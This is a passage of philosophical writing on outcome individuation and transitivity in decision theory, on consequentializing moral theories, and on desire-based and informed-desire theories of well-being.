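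But anyone can say the same, even someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for no reason at all. If we describe each option together with its alternative, he prefers "A rather than B" to "B rather than A", "B rather than C" to "C rather than B", and "C rather than A" to "A rather than C". There are now six outcomes, and none appears in more than one of his preferences. Transitivity applies only where two preferences share an outcome, so it no longer rules out his preferences. If every such distinction is legitimate, the moderate Humean's requirement excludes nothing, and her view permits as much as the extreme Humean's.

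A familiar argument for transitivity does not help here. Suppose Maurice has arranged to stay home, having turned down the mountains. For £10 a time, a travel agent sells him a switch to mountaineering, then a switch to Rome, and then a switch back to staying home. He prefers each new arrangement to the last, and he ends up at home again, £30 poorer. Maurice will deny that this is the holiday he started with, because staying home was cowardly when it meant turning down the mountains, and now it only means turning down Rome. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, makes the general point that such arguments work only if we already count outcomes as coarsely as a market counts goods.

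James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 that transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences. Maurice's new ranking commits him to preferring "home when offered Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering were available, he would no longer be at home with only Rome as the alternative. But he can imagine staying home without it being cowardly, and ask whether he would like that better than the mountains. If he wouldn't, his preferences are intransitive. Dreier also thinks Maurice is irrational if he hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed but doesn't care how the options are paired.

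Filipović answers with the example of Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has nothing against Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but he hates the idea of buying it when he could have Volkswagen. Herb may well have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier requires, such as preferring "Fiat when offered Renault" to Volkswagen. If so, he passes the test, though his preferences seem clearly circular.

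Broome proposes two ways of restoring content to transitivity, which he regards as essentially the same condition. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. If staying home really would be cowardly, Maurice may treat it as a separate outcome and rank it lower. If it wouldn't be, he must be indifferent between the two ways of staying home, and he can't be while he ranks Rome and mountaineering between them.

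A Humean can't accept either remedy, because each implies that a single preference, for one way of staying home over the other, may be irrational no matter how well it fits Maurice's other preferences. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

### Leaving the description to Maurice

In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) argues that Broome blames Humeans for failing to do something that lies outside decision theory. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory required a description of the world that left out nothing relevant. Mamou thinks every decision problem similarly assumes that the description already includes whatever the person cares about. Maurice is irrational if he cares only about where he goes, which gives three outcomes, but rational if he also cares about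 cowardice, which gives four. Maurice can't claim that both descriptions are right, and it isn't the decision theorist's job to choose between them. Mamou would leave that choice to a separate theory of how to represent decisions, which nobody has yet worked out.

Mamou is right that accusations of inconsistency rest on an assumption of this kind. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects chose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But most also preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. If only the number of deaths matters, the two choices are the same, and these answers conflict. Someone who calls them inconsistent assumes that "saved" and "not dead" describe the same outcome, and that the subjects cared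 only about how many people died.

One might hope to avoid the question by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, where dividing an outcome more finely never changes what the theory recommends. In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of staying home, H, is an average over the ways it might turn out. With C for "being a coward",

Des(H) = Des(H and not C) × P(not C | H) + Des(H and C) × P(C | H).

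Suppose Maurice gives staying home without cowardice a desirability of 10, Rome 8, mountaineering 4, and staying home as a coward 0. If he thinks the two ways of staying home are equally likely, staying home as such gets 5. That puts it below Rome and above mountaineering, the reverse of what he prefers in each case when he knows his options. This is consistent, because the 5 is an average over situations that he is never in at once. But the formula takes the 10 and the 0 as given, so it can't settle whether Maurice may rationally value the two ways of staying home differently. Mamou agrees that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational.

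Mamou also admits that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed within the separate theory of representation, so he has moved Broome's problem there without solving it. Filipović doubts that the separate theory could be both Humean and useful. If a person's interests determine which outcomes are different, Herb will say that the pairing of the shares matters to him. He then uses the same interests to divide the outcomes and to rank them, so his ranking will hardly ever be inconsistent. If something other than his interests determines which outcomes are different, the theory relies on a norm that no consistency axiom implies.

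A Humean can also reply that Herb violates the requirement to fit means to ends, which Hume himself accepted. By hypothesis Herb wants only a high return, and the return on Fiat doesn't depend on what other shares his broker mentions. If he really does mind buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, then a high return isn't his only aim, and he is eccentric but not inconsistent. This reply relies on what Herb cares about, not on what he should care about. Transitivity still constrains most people, because they rarely care which alternatives they turned down. But someone who sincerely cared about every pairing could consistently have any preferences at all among the options actually open to him. Broome would call that extreme Humeanism. A moderate Humean may accept this because such people are rare, but she can no longer say that a circle of preferences is irrational whatever the reasons behind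 it.

Filipović would stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement only in some domains, perhaps for investments but not for holidays. This saves the axiom from being empty where it applies, but deciding where it applies still takes the same kind of judgement that Broome said we need. The natural reason for holding investors to transitivity is that it shouldn't matter to them which shares are paired in a choice, while it may matter to Maurice which holidays are.

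### A standard of good or a standard of indifference

Even if Broome is right that we need such a judgement, it might be much weaker than a standard of good. Suppose rationality requires Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying home. He then has only home, Rome and mountaineering to rank. Leaving out ties, there are six ways to rank them, and the requirement permits all six. It rules out his circular preferences without implying that any option is better than another. Similarly, we might agree that it is irrational to care which of two identical coins one receives, and still disagree about whether money is worth having.

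Broome goes further, holding that a difference between outcomes justifies a preference if it makes one of them better, as the absence of cowardice does. Filipović asks what this implies if Maurice has another reason, namely that if he stayed home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Does feeling silly make the outcome worse, or should we disregard it, as we would like to disregard Herb's hatred of certain pairings? This is difficult to answer without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is reasonable, and if we have to decide that first, appealing to goodness hasn't helped us.

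There is also a danger of circularity. In the preface to *Weighing goods*, Broome leaves it open whether a person's good is determined by her preferences. Suppose Maurice's good does consist in getting what he prefers, and only his good is at stake. Then if he prefers one way of staying home to another, it is better for him. That justifies distinguishing the two, and transitivity is empty again. So goodness can limit redescription only if it consists at least partly in something other than people's preferences.

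But a requirement of indifference could have another source. Perhaps a difference may rationally matter to people only if they can give a reason for caring about it that others can understand, or only if they would still care about it after reflection. Neither condition is a claim about what is good. Believers in an independent standard can reply that we understand Maurice and not Herb because cowardice really is bad and an unlucky pairing of shares isn't. That may be the best explanation, but they would have to argue for it separately. The worry that consistency would otherwise be an empty requirement shows at most that some differences must not count.

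That weaker conclusion still affects every VNM scale. The woman's scale implies that she should prefer an even chance of 20 or 40 years to a 0.8 chance of 40 years with death otherwise. Suppose she prefers the 0.8 chance. She might explain that getting 20 years by losing a toss for 40 is worse than having 20 years for certain, because she would always think about the years she lost. If the disappointing 20 years have a utility of only 0.5, the even chance has a utility of 0.75 and her preferences are consistent. The measured utility of 0.7 would then apply to 20 certain years and not to 20 years that result from a gamble. Whoever builds the scale has to decide whether these are the same outcome, and the axioms don't determine the answer.

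### Describing duties as outcomes

Moral philosophers use Maurice's device on a larger scale. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Their opponents reply that some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they have the best outcome. A consequentialist can answer by redescribing the outcomes, which philosophers call consequentializing the opposing theory. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act the opposing theory treats as relevant "and build them into the consequences". If the theory prohibits breaking promises, a broken promise is itself a bad consequence.

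The recipe works only if the outcome of an act includes everything that would be true if the person did it, even the fact that he did it, and sometimes that isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if broken promises are bad, two are presumably worse than one. To agree that Abe should keep his promise, the consequentialist has to give him a ranking of his own, in which his breaking a promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs, although a bystander would rank the same outcomes the other way round.

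Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this can be done for any plausible moral theory. The most mechanical method is to use the original theory to determine which acts are permissible, then rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. The new theory must then agree with the original about what people should do, and we can represent someone who follows either as maximising something.

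However, a ranking made in this way can't support the moral view it represents. It would be circular to say that Abe should keep his promise because the outcome in which he keeps it ranks higher, when it ranks higher only because he should keep his promise. In the same way, the woman's utilities could not justify the preferences they came from. A theory that required people to break their promises would yield a ranking just as easily.

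The encyclopedia points out that the trick also works in other directions. Some Kantians hold that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we assume that an act shows such respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, their theory agrees with Bentham about every act. A theory that bases rightness on God's will would agree with him too, if we assume that God wills whatever maximises pleasure. If the same verdicts can be described as maximising value, respecting humanity or obeying God, the fact that they fit one of these descriptions is no evidence for the theory behind it.

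Some philosophers consequentialize for more ambitious reasons. They start from judgements about which outcomes a person ought to prefer. For example, a mother may think that a rescuer ought to save the larger of two drowning groups, and still think that she ought to hope he saves the smaller one, which includes her child. Such judgements don't come from a verdict about what the rescuer should do, so they can conflict with a moral theory's verdicts. Portmore and others then revise one or the other until the two agree. The resulting ranking can give some support to a moral view, but only because of the judgements that went into it.

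Seth Lazar's aim is more practical. He wants to extend a theory of duties to situations where people don't know what their acts will bring about. He can apply decision theory once he has a ranking of outcomes, but verdicts about cases without risk give only the order of outcomes, and expected values also require the sizes of the differences between them. Knowing that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save a stranger's arm doesn't tell us how small a risk of killing would be acceptable. We have to make that further moral judgement before we can calculate expected values.

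Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialized. He lets consequentializers use "the good" to mean whatever people ought to maximise, which he compares to the technical use of "utility". But he insists that there be exactly one such thing, with one ranking of outcomes that is the same for everyone. Abe's theory fails this condition because it gives Abe and the bystander different rankings. Combining the rankings into one doesn't help, because the theory's verdicts don't settle how Abe's outcomes compare with anyone else's. Many combined rankings fit those verdicts equally well, so none of them is the good. Those who want only a separate function for each person to maximise can ignore this objection, since decision theorists never supposed that everyone has the same utilities.

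Theories that allow moral dilemmas, situations in which every available act is wrong, are hard to represent with consistent preferences for a different reason. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has at least one outcome at the top, and a consequentialist must call the act that leads to it right. Martin Peterson has suggested ranking the outcomes in a circle so that each has another above it, but that ranking is intransitive, which was also the fault in Maurice's original preferences.

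Brown's last group includes theories on which people need only do well enough. One such theory might permit any act that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If the options produce 80, 100 and 120 units, the cut-off is 96, so producing 100 is right and producing 80 is wrong. If the third option produces 60 instead of 120, the cut-off drops to 80, so producing either 80 or 100 is right. No single ranking of outcomes can give both results, because the outcome with 100 would have to rank above the outcome with 80 in the first case and equal to it in the second.

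A consequentializer could distinguish "80 when 120 was available" from "80 when it wasn't", just as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying home. Brown rejects this for the same reason he rejects separate rankings for different people. As long as a theory always permits at least one act, consequentialists who accept both kinds of distinction without limit can represent it as maximising something. The claim that people ought to maximise the good would then rule out only moral dilemmas.

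## Grounding value in actual desires

Consistency requirements don't establish what is good for a person, but we could settle the matter by assuming that what is good for her is simply what she prefers. The woman is indifferent between 20 certain years and a 0.7 chance of 40, so on this premise the two are equally good for her. Nobody could object that 20 years is really only as good as a 0.6 chance of 40 and that her dread of operating theatres explains the difference, because nothing apart from her preferences would determine what is good for her. Her utility function would therefore rank options by how good they are for her.

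Philosophers call this idea the desire theory of well-being, and mostly use "desire" and "preference" interchangeably. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds an early version in Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that people call good whatever they desire. The theory took hold in the twentieth century, especially among economists. Pigou had used desires as an indirect measure of satisfaction, which he thought was what mattered. Later welfare economists stopped appealing to satisfaction and equated well-being with the fulfilment of preferences.

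### Why anyone would believe it

Harsanyi called the central idea "preference autonomy". He wrote that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". An official who overrules the woman about her operation claims to know better than she does what her remaining years are worth to her, and it is hard to see how the official could know that. This argument is not a proof, since one can respect a friend's decision and still think it a bad one.

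A better argument starts from motivation. Peter Railton holds that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. As Heathwood says, it is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. Desiring something is the most obvious way to find it attractive.

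The theory also needs no separate list of good things. Nearly everyone wants pleasure, knowledge and friends, which would explain why these seem good for everyone. If someone truly has no interest in knowledge, the claim that knowledge doesn't benefit him is at least as plausible as the claim that he is missing out.

David Gauthier connected the idea with decision theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from bargains among people pursuing their own preferences. He observed that "the theory of rational choice implicitly identifies value with utility" (quoted on the blog Crawl Across the Ocean, 2009), and he thought the identification was right if the preferences meet two conditions. They must be coherent, so that a utility function exists, and they must be "considered". Gauthier held that people show their preferences both in what they choose and in the attitudes they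 express. A preference is considered if the two agree and would still agree after enough experience and reflection. A man who says he prefers novels to television but watches television every night has no considered preference between them, so on Gauthier's account there is as yet no fact about which he values more.

When both conditions hold, Gauthier takes value to be the measure of the person's preference. Value is then subjective, because it depends on attitudes, and relative, because each person's preferences determine value only for that person. But Gauthier's "value" covers whatever a person cares about, including her children and her causes. That all of this is part of her own well-being is a further claim, and several of the objections below are to this claim.

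### The thing desired or the getting of it

Even if desire is the source of value, it isn't obvious what has the value. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) argue for different answers. Suppose people want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. On the object version, which Rabinowicz defends, the forest's survival is good because people want it. On the satisfaction version, which Österberg defends, the good thing is that people get what they want, whatever that is.

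Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, gives the example of someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity. She cares about physics but may not care at all about having one more satisfied desire. The satisfaction version therefore places value in something that need not move her, and loses the tie to motivation that made the desire theory attractive. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, makes the same kind of argument about a person's own good. If the combination of wanting something and getting it is good for her regardless of her attitude to that combination, the theory becomes an objective list theory with one item on the list.

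In the object version, Rabinowicz lets people's actual preferences determine what is valuable in every possible situation, including situations where they would have had other preferences. If we now want the forest to survive even in a world where nobody would care about it, its survival would be good in that world too. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) object that this is no longer a theory about welfare, since it allows a world to be valuable even if it contains no preferences to satisfy.

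The difference matters when someone can satisfy a desire either by changing the world or by changing the desire. Suppose a government fells the forest and puts a drug in the water that makes everyone want farmland just as strongly. On the satisfaction version, this is as good as leaving the forest and the desires alone, but on Rabinowicz's version it is worse, because our present preferences determine value and they favour the forest. Van Roojen (1996) points out, however, that an object theorist could let value depend on the desires people would have in each situation, and the outcome would then be just as good, as it is for Österberg. Rabinowicz's verdict therefore depends on giving priority to present desires, which is a further assumption beyond the claim that desire makes things good.

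The same question arises within one life. Dale Dorsey's *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018) starts from the worry that, if satisfying our preferences is what benefits us, we seem to have equal prudential reason to get what we want and to learn to want what we have. In one of his examples, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the last tests to become one or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer being a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent.

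Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, disagrees. He argues that Faith will be equally well off either way and that our unease comes from influences that shouldn't count, such as a dislike of mind-altering pills and a feeling that astronauts achieve more. To avoid these influences, he gives the case of Riesen, who has to paint his house white or grey. Riesen now prefers white but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it a little longer, and he will be glad of whichever colour he ends up with. It seems absurd to say he has more reason to stop thinking and buy white paint.

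Heathwood is right about Riesen, but the paint case is easy because so little of Riesen's life depends on the colour. Zinke describes a harder case in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. She agrees that changing a desire is sometimes right. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might do well to interest her in painting. But Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied desires and installs the strongest possible desires for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, a person plugged into the machine would passionately want it to have died on a Tuesday. Plugging everyone in would satisfy desire as fully as possible, but few people would call it the best thing that could happen to them.

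Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy existing preferences where we can and change them only where we can't. The rule gives sensible results for both the teenager and the machine, but she objects that the value of satisfied preferences gives us no reason to follow it. The natural reasons for the rule concern autonomy, or being the author of one's own wants, and a theory that counts only satisfied preferences can't appeal to them.

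### The stranger on the train

Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what appears to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowing. In the ordinary form of the theory, a desire is satisfied if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person hears of it. The theory therefore implies that the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he thought implausible.

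Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could be the case at a given time only if the person existed then. Parfit's desire fails this test, since the stranger could recover even if Parfit did not exist. But a football fan's desire that her team win also fails, and if she has hoped for little else all season, it seems wrong to deny that the win was good for her.

Heathwood prefers to require that the person be aware of getting what she wants. The fan benefits when she sees the final whistle, and Parfit would benefit if he learned of the cure. A drawback is that a husband's affair does not harm his wife if she never finds out and it never affects her experience, even though his faithfulness may be what she wants most. Others disagree with Parfit and hold that his life did go better when the stranger recovered.

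Awareness seems the more natural of the two restrictions, but either one separates a person's good from her utility function. She prefers a world where the stranger recovers without her knowing to an otherwise identical world where the stranger dies, and her utility function reflects that preference. If the stranger's recovery makes her no better off, her utility function represents more than her own good.

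### The father's life insurance

Overvold's best-known objection concerns a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself, making it look like an accident, and his sons go on to happy lives. Had he lived, he would sometimes have felt guilty about not sending them to the college, but he would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life. He knew all this when he made his choice.

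This looks like self-sacrifice, but on the simple theory it can't be. A person sacrifices himself only if he acts voluntarily, knows what he is doing, and does something worse for him than an alternative. Overvold assumes that a person who acts voluntarily does what he most prefers. If he also knows the facts, his preference doesn't rest on a mistake. On the simple theory, what he most prefers is then best for him, so he hasn't done anything worse for himself. The same argument applies to every informed act, so the theory implies that even acting from what Sen called commitment is a way of doing well for oneself.

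In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011), Heathwood replies that Overvold has refuted only one kind of desire theory. On that kind, which he calls Life Preferentism, the best life for a person is the one he now prefers among the possible lives. Heathwood's alternative, Desire Satisfactionism, evaluates each life by adding up the desires that the person has and satisfies during it, weighted by their strength, and subtracting the frustrated ones. The father's short life contains one great satisfaction and little else, while his long life would have contained decades of satisfied desires, enough to outweigh his regrets about the college. The long life would therefore have been better for him, so he made a real sacrifice even though he preferred the short one.

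A critic might offer a case that doesn't involve the distant future. Alice badly wants to go dancing on Friday night, but she helps at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She stays all evening, so presumably she wants to be there more than at the disco, and Desire Satisfactionism seems to imply that she has sacrificed nothing. Heathwood answers that we have to count the desires Alice would have had at the disco, for the song that was playing or the person she was dancing with, rather than her weaker desires for these things while serving soup. If we suppose that she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is no longer clear that she gave anything up.

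This is a good defense of the desire theory, but it requires giving up the claim that a utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are for a person. The father prefers the short life, so any utility function that represents his preferences gives it the higher number. According to Desire Satisfactionism, however, the longer life is better for him.

Parfit's addiction case is also a problem for adding up desires. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. He will supply the doses for life. You will satisfy a powerful desire each morning, so the sum rises, yet hardly anyone would accept. Parfit concluded that we should count only people's "global" desires, which are about their lives, or large parts of them, taken as a whole. But Life Preferentism relies on those same desires,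 and the father's global desire was for the short life, so a desire theorist who returns to them to handle the addict faces Overvold's objection again. Heathwood suggests instead that we count only desires whose objects genuinely appeal to the person, since the addict is driven to the drug without finding anything attractive in it.

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, shows what happens if a moral theory treats every preference as part of the person's well-being, as he thinks decision theorists tend to do. He borrows an example from Allan Gibbard. Iago wants a whole cake for himself. Desdemona would happily eat all of it if whatever she left would go to waste, but she prefers an even split because she thinks it fair. A compromise halfway between their preferences gives Iago three quarters of the cake and Desdemona a quarter.

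The problem gets worse if Desdemona accepts the theory. She now thinks she ought to have a quarter, and so prefers that. The theory then gives her an eighth, which is halfway between her new preference and Iago's. If she adjusts her preference again, she gets a sixteenth, and her share keeps shrinking towards nothing. The procedure has counted Iago's interests twice, once as his own and once through her concern for fairness. Arrow wrote in 1987 that the problem had long bothered him. It hardly seemed reasonable to him to penalise altruists, but he found it hard to state a coherent position.

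### Wanting to be badly off

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, works out what the desire theory implies about a self-loathing man in a bar who wants to be badly off for its own sake, not as a punishment. Suppose his other desires, for a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, are mostly frustrated and contribute −6 to his present well-being. His desire to be badly off, meaning to have well-being below zero, has a strength of 10.

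If he is badly off, his desire to be badly off is satisfied, and his well-being is −6 + 10 = 4, so he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, the desire is frustrated, and his well-being is −6 − 10 = −16, so he is badly off, and both assumptions lead to a contradiction.

A desire theorist can deny that anyone could have this desire. On one common account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways one believes will bring it about, and nobody can be disposed to bring about a contradiction. But suppose Ann's only desire is that Bob be well off, and Bob's only desire is that Ann be badly off. The same contradiction follows, and it would be odd if we could conclude from a theory of well-being that no two people have ever had these desires.

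Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied to a degree, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Say that well-being at a moment can range from −90 to 90, and that the man's desire is satisfied to degree −W/90 when his well-being is W. Then

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/90),

which gives W = −5.4. The man is badly off, his desire to be so is satisfied to degree 0.06, and that improves his life by 0.6, not enough to lift him above zero. The straight-line formula is only the simplest choice. Any formula will do if the degree of satisfaction changes continuously with well-being, because the two sides of the equation must then meet somewhere.

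Skow has to deny that anyone can want to be badly off in an all-or-nothing way, so that a welfare level of −0.1 would satisfy him completely and 0 not at all. That seems a minor drawback. But his repair doesn't help the simplest theory, which says that "better for her" just means "preferred by her". Suppose someone prefers one option to another exactly when it is worse for her. Any option she preferred would be both better and worse for her than the alternative, which is impossible, so she can't prefer any option to another. Yet people who hate themselves usually do prefer some options to others. Few people have the preferences described here, but the case shows again that the theory is more plausible when we don't read a person's good directly from her ranking.

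### Desires that adapt and desires that change

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The book examines people who stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change, which Elster distinguishes from deliberately training oneself to want other things. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in a village in southern India that had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation. If a woman in that position truly wants nothing better, the desire theory seems to imply that she lacks nothing, and that teaching her to want clean water makes her worse off until the water arrives.

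Desire theorists can reply that adaptation is rarely so complete. A woman who has stopped hoping for a well still wants not to be exhausted and wants her children not to fall ill, and bad water frustrates those desires every week. If they follow Heathwood and judge each life by the desires she would have in it, they can add that she would satisfy more and stronger desires with clean water than without it, whatever she now thinks about having it. Both replies seem right, but they don't address the possible case in which the adaptation is complete.

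Donald Bruckner has defended some adapted preferences even there. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess isn't deceived about chess, and it would be insulting to tell him that his new contentment doesn't count. But if we accept his adaptation and reject the villagers', we need a reason. Perhaps he endorses the change on reflection and they have had no chance to, or he chose his change and theirs happened without their noticing. On either answer, the origin of a desire matters as well as its satisfaction. Nussbaum concluded that we need a standard that doesn't depend on preferences at all.

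Desires also change without any pressure. Richard Brandt, who once defended the theory, came to see this as its fundamental problem. Suppose a man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but when the day comes the idea horrifies him. It seems best for him not to jump, however long and strongly he wanted to. R. M. Hare concluded more generally that desires should count only if they are about the time at which they are held. He called these "now-for-now" and "then-for-then" preferences.

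But suppose the man will regret for the rest of his life that he didn't jump. Then it may have been in his interest to force himself into the aeroplane, for the sake of his later desire to have jumped. That would make the theory lopsided, since it would count wishes about the past but ignore wishes about the future. Heathwood notes that awareness might explain the difference, because people can know that a wish about the past has come true but can't yet know that a wish about the future will.

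The problem is more basic for decision theory, because a utility function represents a person's preferences at one time, and the man has different functions at 30, 40 and 50. If each function ranks lives by how good they are for him, the same life can be the best one open to him at 30 and a poor one at 50. Heathwood finds this unintelligible. He thinks it makes no more sense to relativise the goodness of a whole life to a date than to relativise its length. Adding up the desires within each life avoids the problem, but ranking lives by these totals need not match any ranking the man has ever had.

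### Whether a firm has a good

A shipping company's board could follow a written rule that ranks every prospect by expected long-run profit, and follow it so strictly that the company's choices satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The company would then have a utility function, and a more consistent one than most people have. If a person's good is what she prefers, it is hard to see why the same isn't true of the company.

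Nothing in the standard desire theory rules this out. A desire can be satisfied without any feeling of satisfaction, and if a desire is only a disposition to act in ways that one's information suggests will bring something about, the company has many desires. Its owners might dissolve it in a way that left every employee, customer and shareholder exactly as well off as before. The company would then never make the profits it was set up to pursue. If having a utility function is enough for having a good, the company has suffered a loss that we should weigh against the interests of people. That is very hard to believe. People do say that a merger would be good for a company, but they also say that oil is good for an engine, without meaning that the engine has interests we should weigh against our own.

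A defender might answer that the desire theory specifies what is good for beings that have a good, but leaves open which beings those are. People and dogs qualify because they can feel, and companies don't. This position is consistent but puzzling, because feelings would determine whether anything can be good for someone yet play no part in what is good for her. If a stranger's recovery improves Parfit's life without Parfit knowing about it, his capacity for feeling contributes nothing to that improvement.

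The other solution is to use a stricter definition of desire. The philosopher L. W. Sumner thinks that preference bears on welfare only when it means finding something appealing, not when it means merely being disposed to pursue it. Heathwood considers the same restriction for Parfit's addict, and compares it with the psychologist Kent Berridge's finding that "wanting" can occur without "liking". On this view, nothing is good for the company, because it finds nothing appealing. I think this is the more natural answer to both cases, but a utility function contains no information about appeal, so two agents could have identical utilities for every prospect even if things could be good or bad for only one of them.

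### Which comes first

People often want things because they think them good. Someone considering a move to another city asks whether it would be good for her, and begins to want it if she decides that it would. The desire theory reverses this order, so that the move is good for her because she wants it. Philosophers call the objection to this reversal a Euthyphro objection, after the dialogue in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Baruch Spinoza took the desire theorist's side in 1677, when he wrote that we judge things good because we desire them.

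Spinoza is right about some desires. Van Weelden's example is Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner. She need not think that meeting him is valuable in itself, and if it is good for her, the only possible reason seems to be that she wants it. Many thoughts about what is good for us also fit the theory once we spell them out. The woman thinking of moving may be asking whether moving would get her other things she wants, such as a shorter commute and more time with her sister.

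Rabinowicz has a more general reply. He separates the features for which people value a thing from what gives it value. When asked why the rainforest is worth keeping, its defenders talk about its plants and animals, not their own desires. Similarly, a chess player explains why a move is legal by pointing to the board, although the move is legal only because people adopted the rules of chess. The defenders' desires play the same role as those rules, so people can want the forest to survive because of what it is like, and its survival can still be good because they want it.

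Grounding value in actual desires works for people who want something because of its features. It works less well for people who want it because they judge that those features make it good, and who would stop wanting it if they changed their minds. For example, a woman might give up law for teaching because she thinks teaching is a better way to spend a life. She thinks she could be mistaken about this, whereas a chess player who knows that the rules are a convention doesn't think his opponents would be mistaken to adopt others. But if wanting to teach is what makes teaching good for her, her judgement had nothing to be right about before she wanted to teach, and couldn't be wrong while she still did.

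This is consistent, because a desire might begin in a false belief about value and still make its object good for the person who has it, just as someone can take up the piano for a silly reason and come to live for it. But the desire theory was meant to respect each person's judgement about her own life. It implies that teaching is good for the teacher but that she is wrong about why, since she thinks teaching was worth wanting before she wanted it.

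## Grounding value in corrected desires

The woman who gives up law for teaching may picture eager pupils and long holidays, then find within a term that she can't stand the job. A desire theorist can allow for this mistake by counting the desires she would have if she knew what teaching was like. On this version of the theory, Ron is better off with drug A even while he asks for drug B. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something that would benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of someone who has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

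The idea predates the modern desire theory. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Philosophers now call theories of this kind full-information or informed-desire theories.

More information helps only when a preference rests on a mistake. The father who died for his life insurance knew all the facts, so his informed preference is still for the short life. The shipping company would still have no feelings if it were better informed.

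### Three ways to correct a desire

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive what he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as she can, the likely consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Suppose the woman who dreads operating theatres thinks often and vividly about how an anaesthetised patient feels nothing. If her dread fades, she may accept a 0.6 chance of 40 years in place of a certain 20, and her corrected utility for 20 years is then 0.6. If the dread persists, it counts as rational and the 0.7 stands, without anyone having to decide whether operating theatres are worth dreading.

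Brandt based this on a theory of how desires arise, which he set out again in *The Rational Criticism of Preferences* (1998). People come to want a type of event more if it has accompanied pleasant events in the past, so a desire may rest on a few unusual experiences. Someone who once had a vicious dog may dislike all dogs for life. Brandt listed seven such defects in how preferences arise, including passing moods, the suggestions of teachers and a failure to notice unpleasant facts. He counted a preference as rationally criticised only if thinking about its defective origin changes the preference.

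Harsanyi finds Brandt's test unacceptable. An addict may conclude after careful thought that he would be much better off without his drug, yet still crave it however vividly he reflects. The craving is then rational by Brandt's test. Harsanyi asks why the addict should let a psychological procedure overrule his own judgement when he could try medication or hypnosis instead. Brandt might reply that the addict's desire to be free of the drug would survive the procedure too. It probably would, but we would still need to know which desire has priority. The craving may be more intense, and the addict may act on it, but Harsanyi thinks neither fact matters if the addict would rather be rid of it. He therefore prefers to speak of informed preferences, which include a person's priorities, rather than informed desires.

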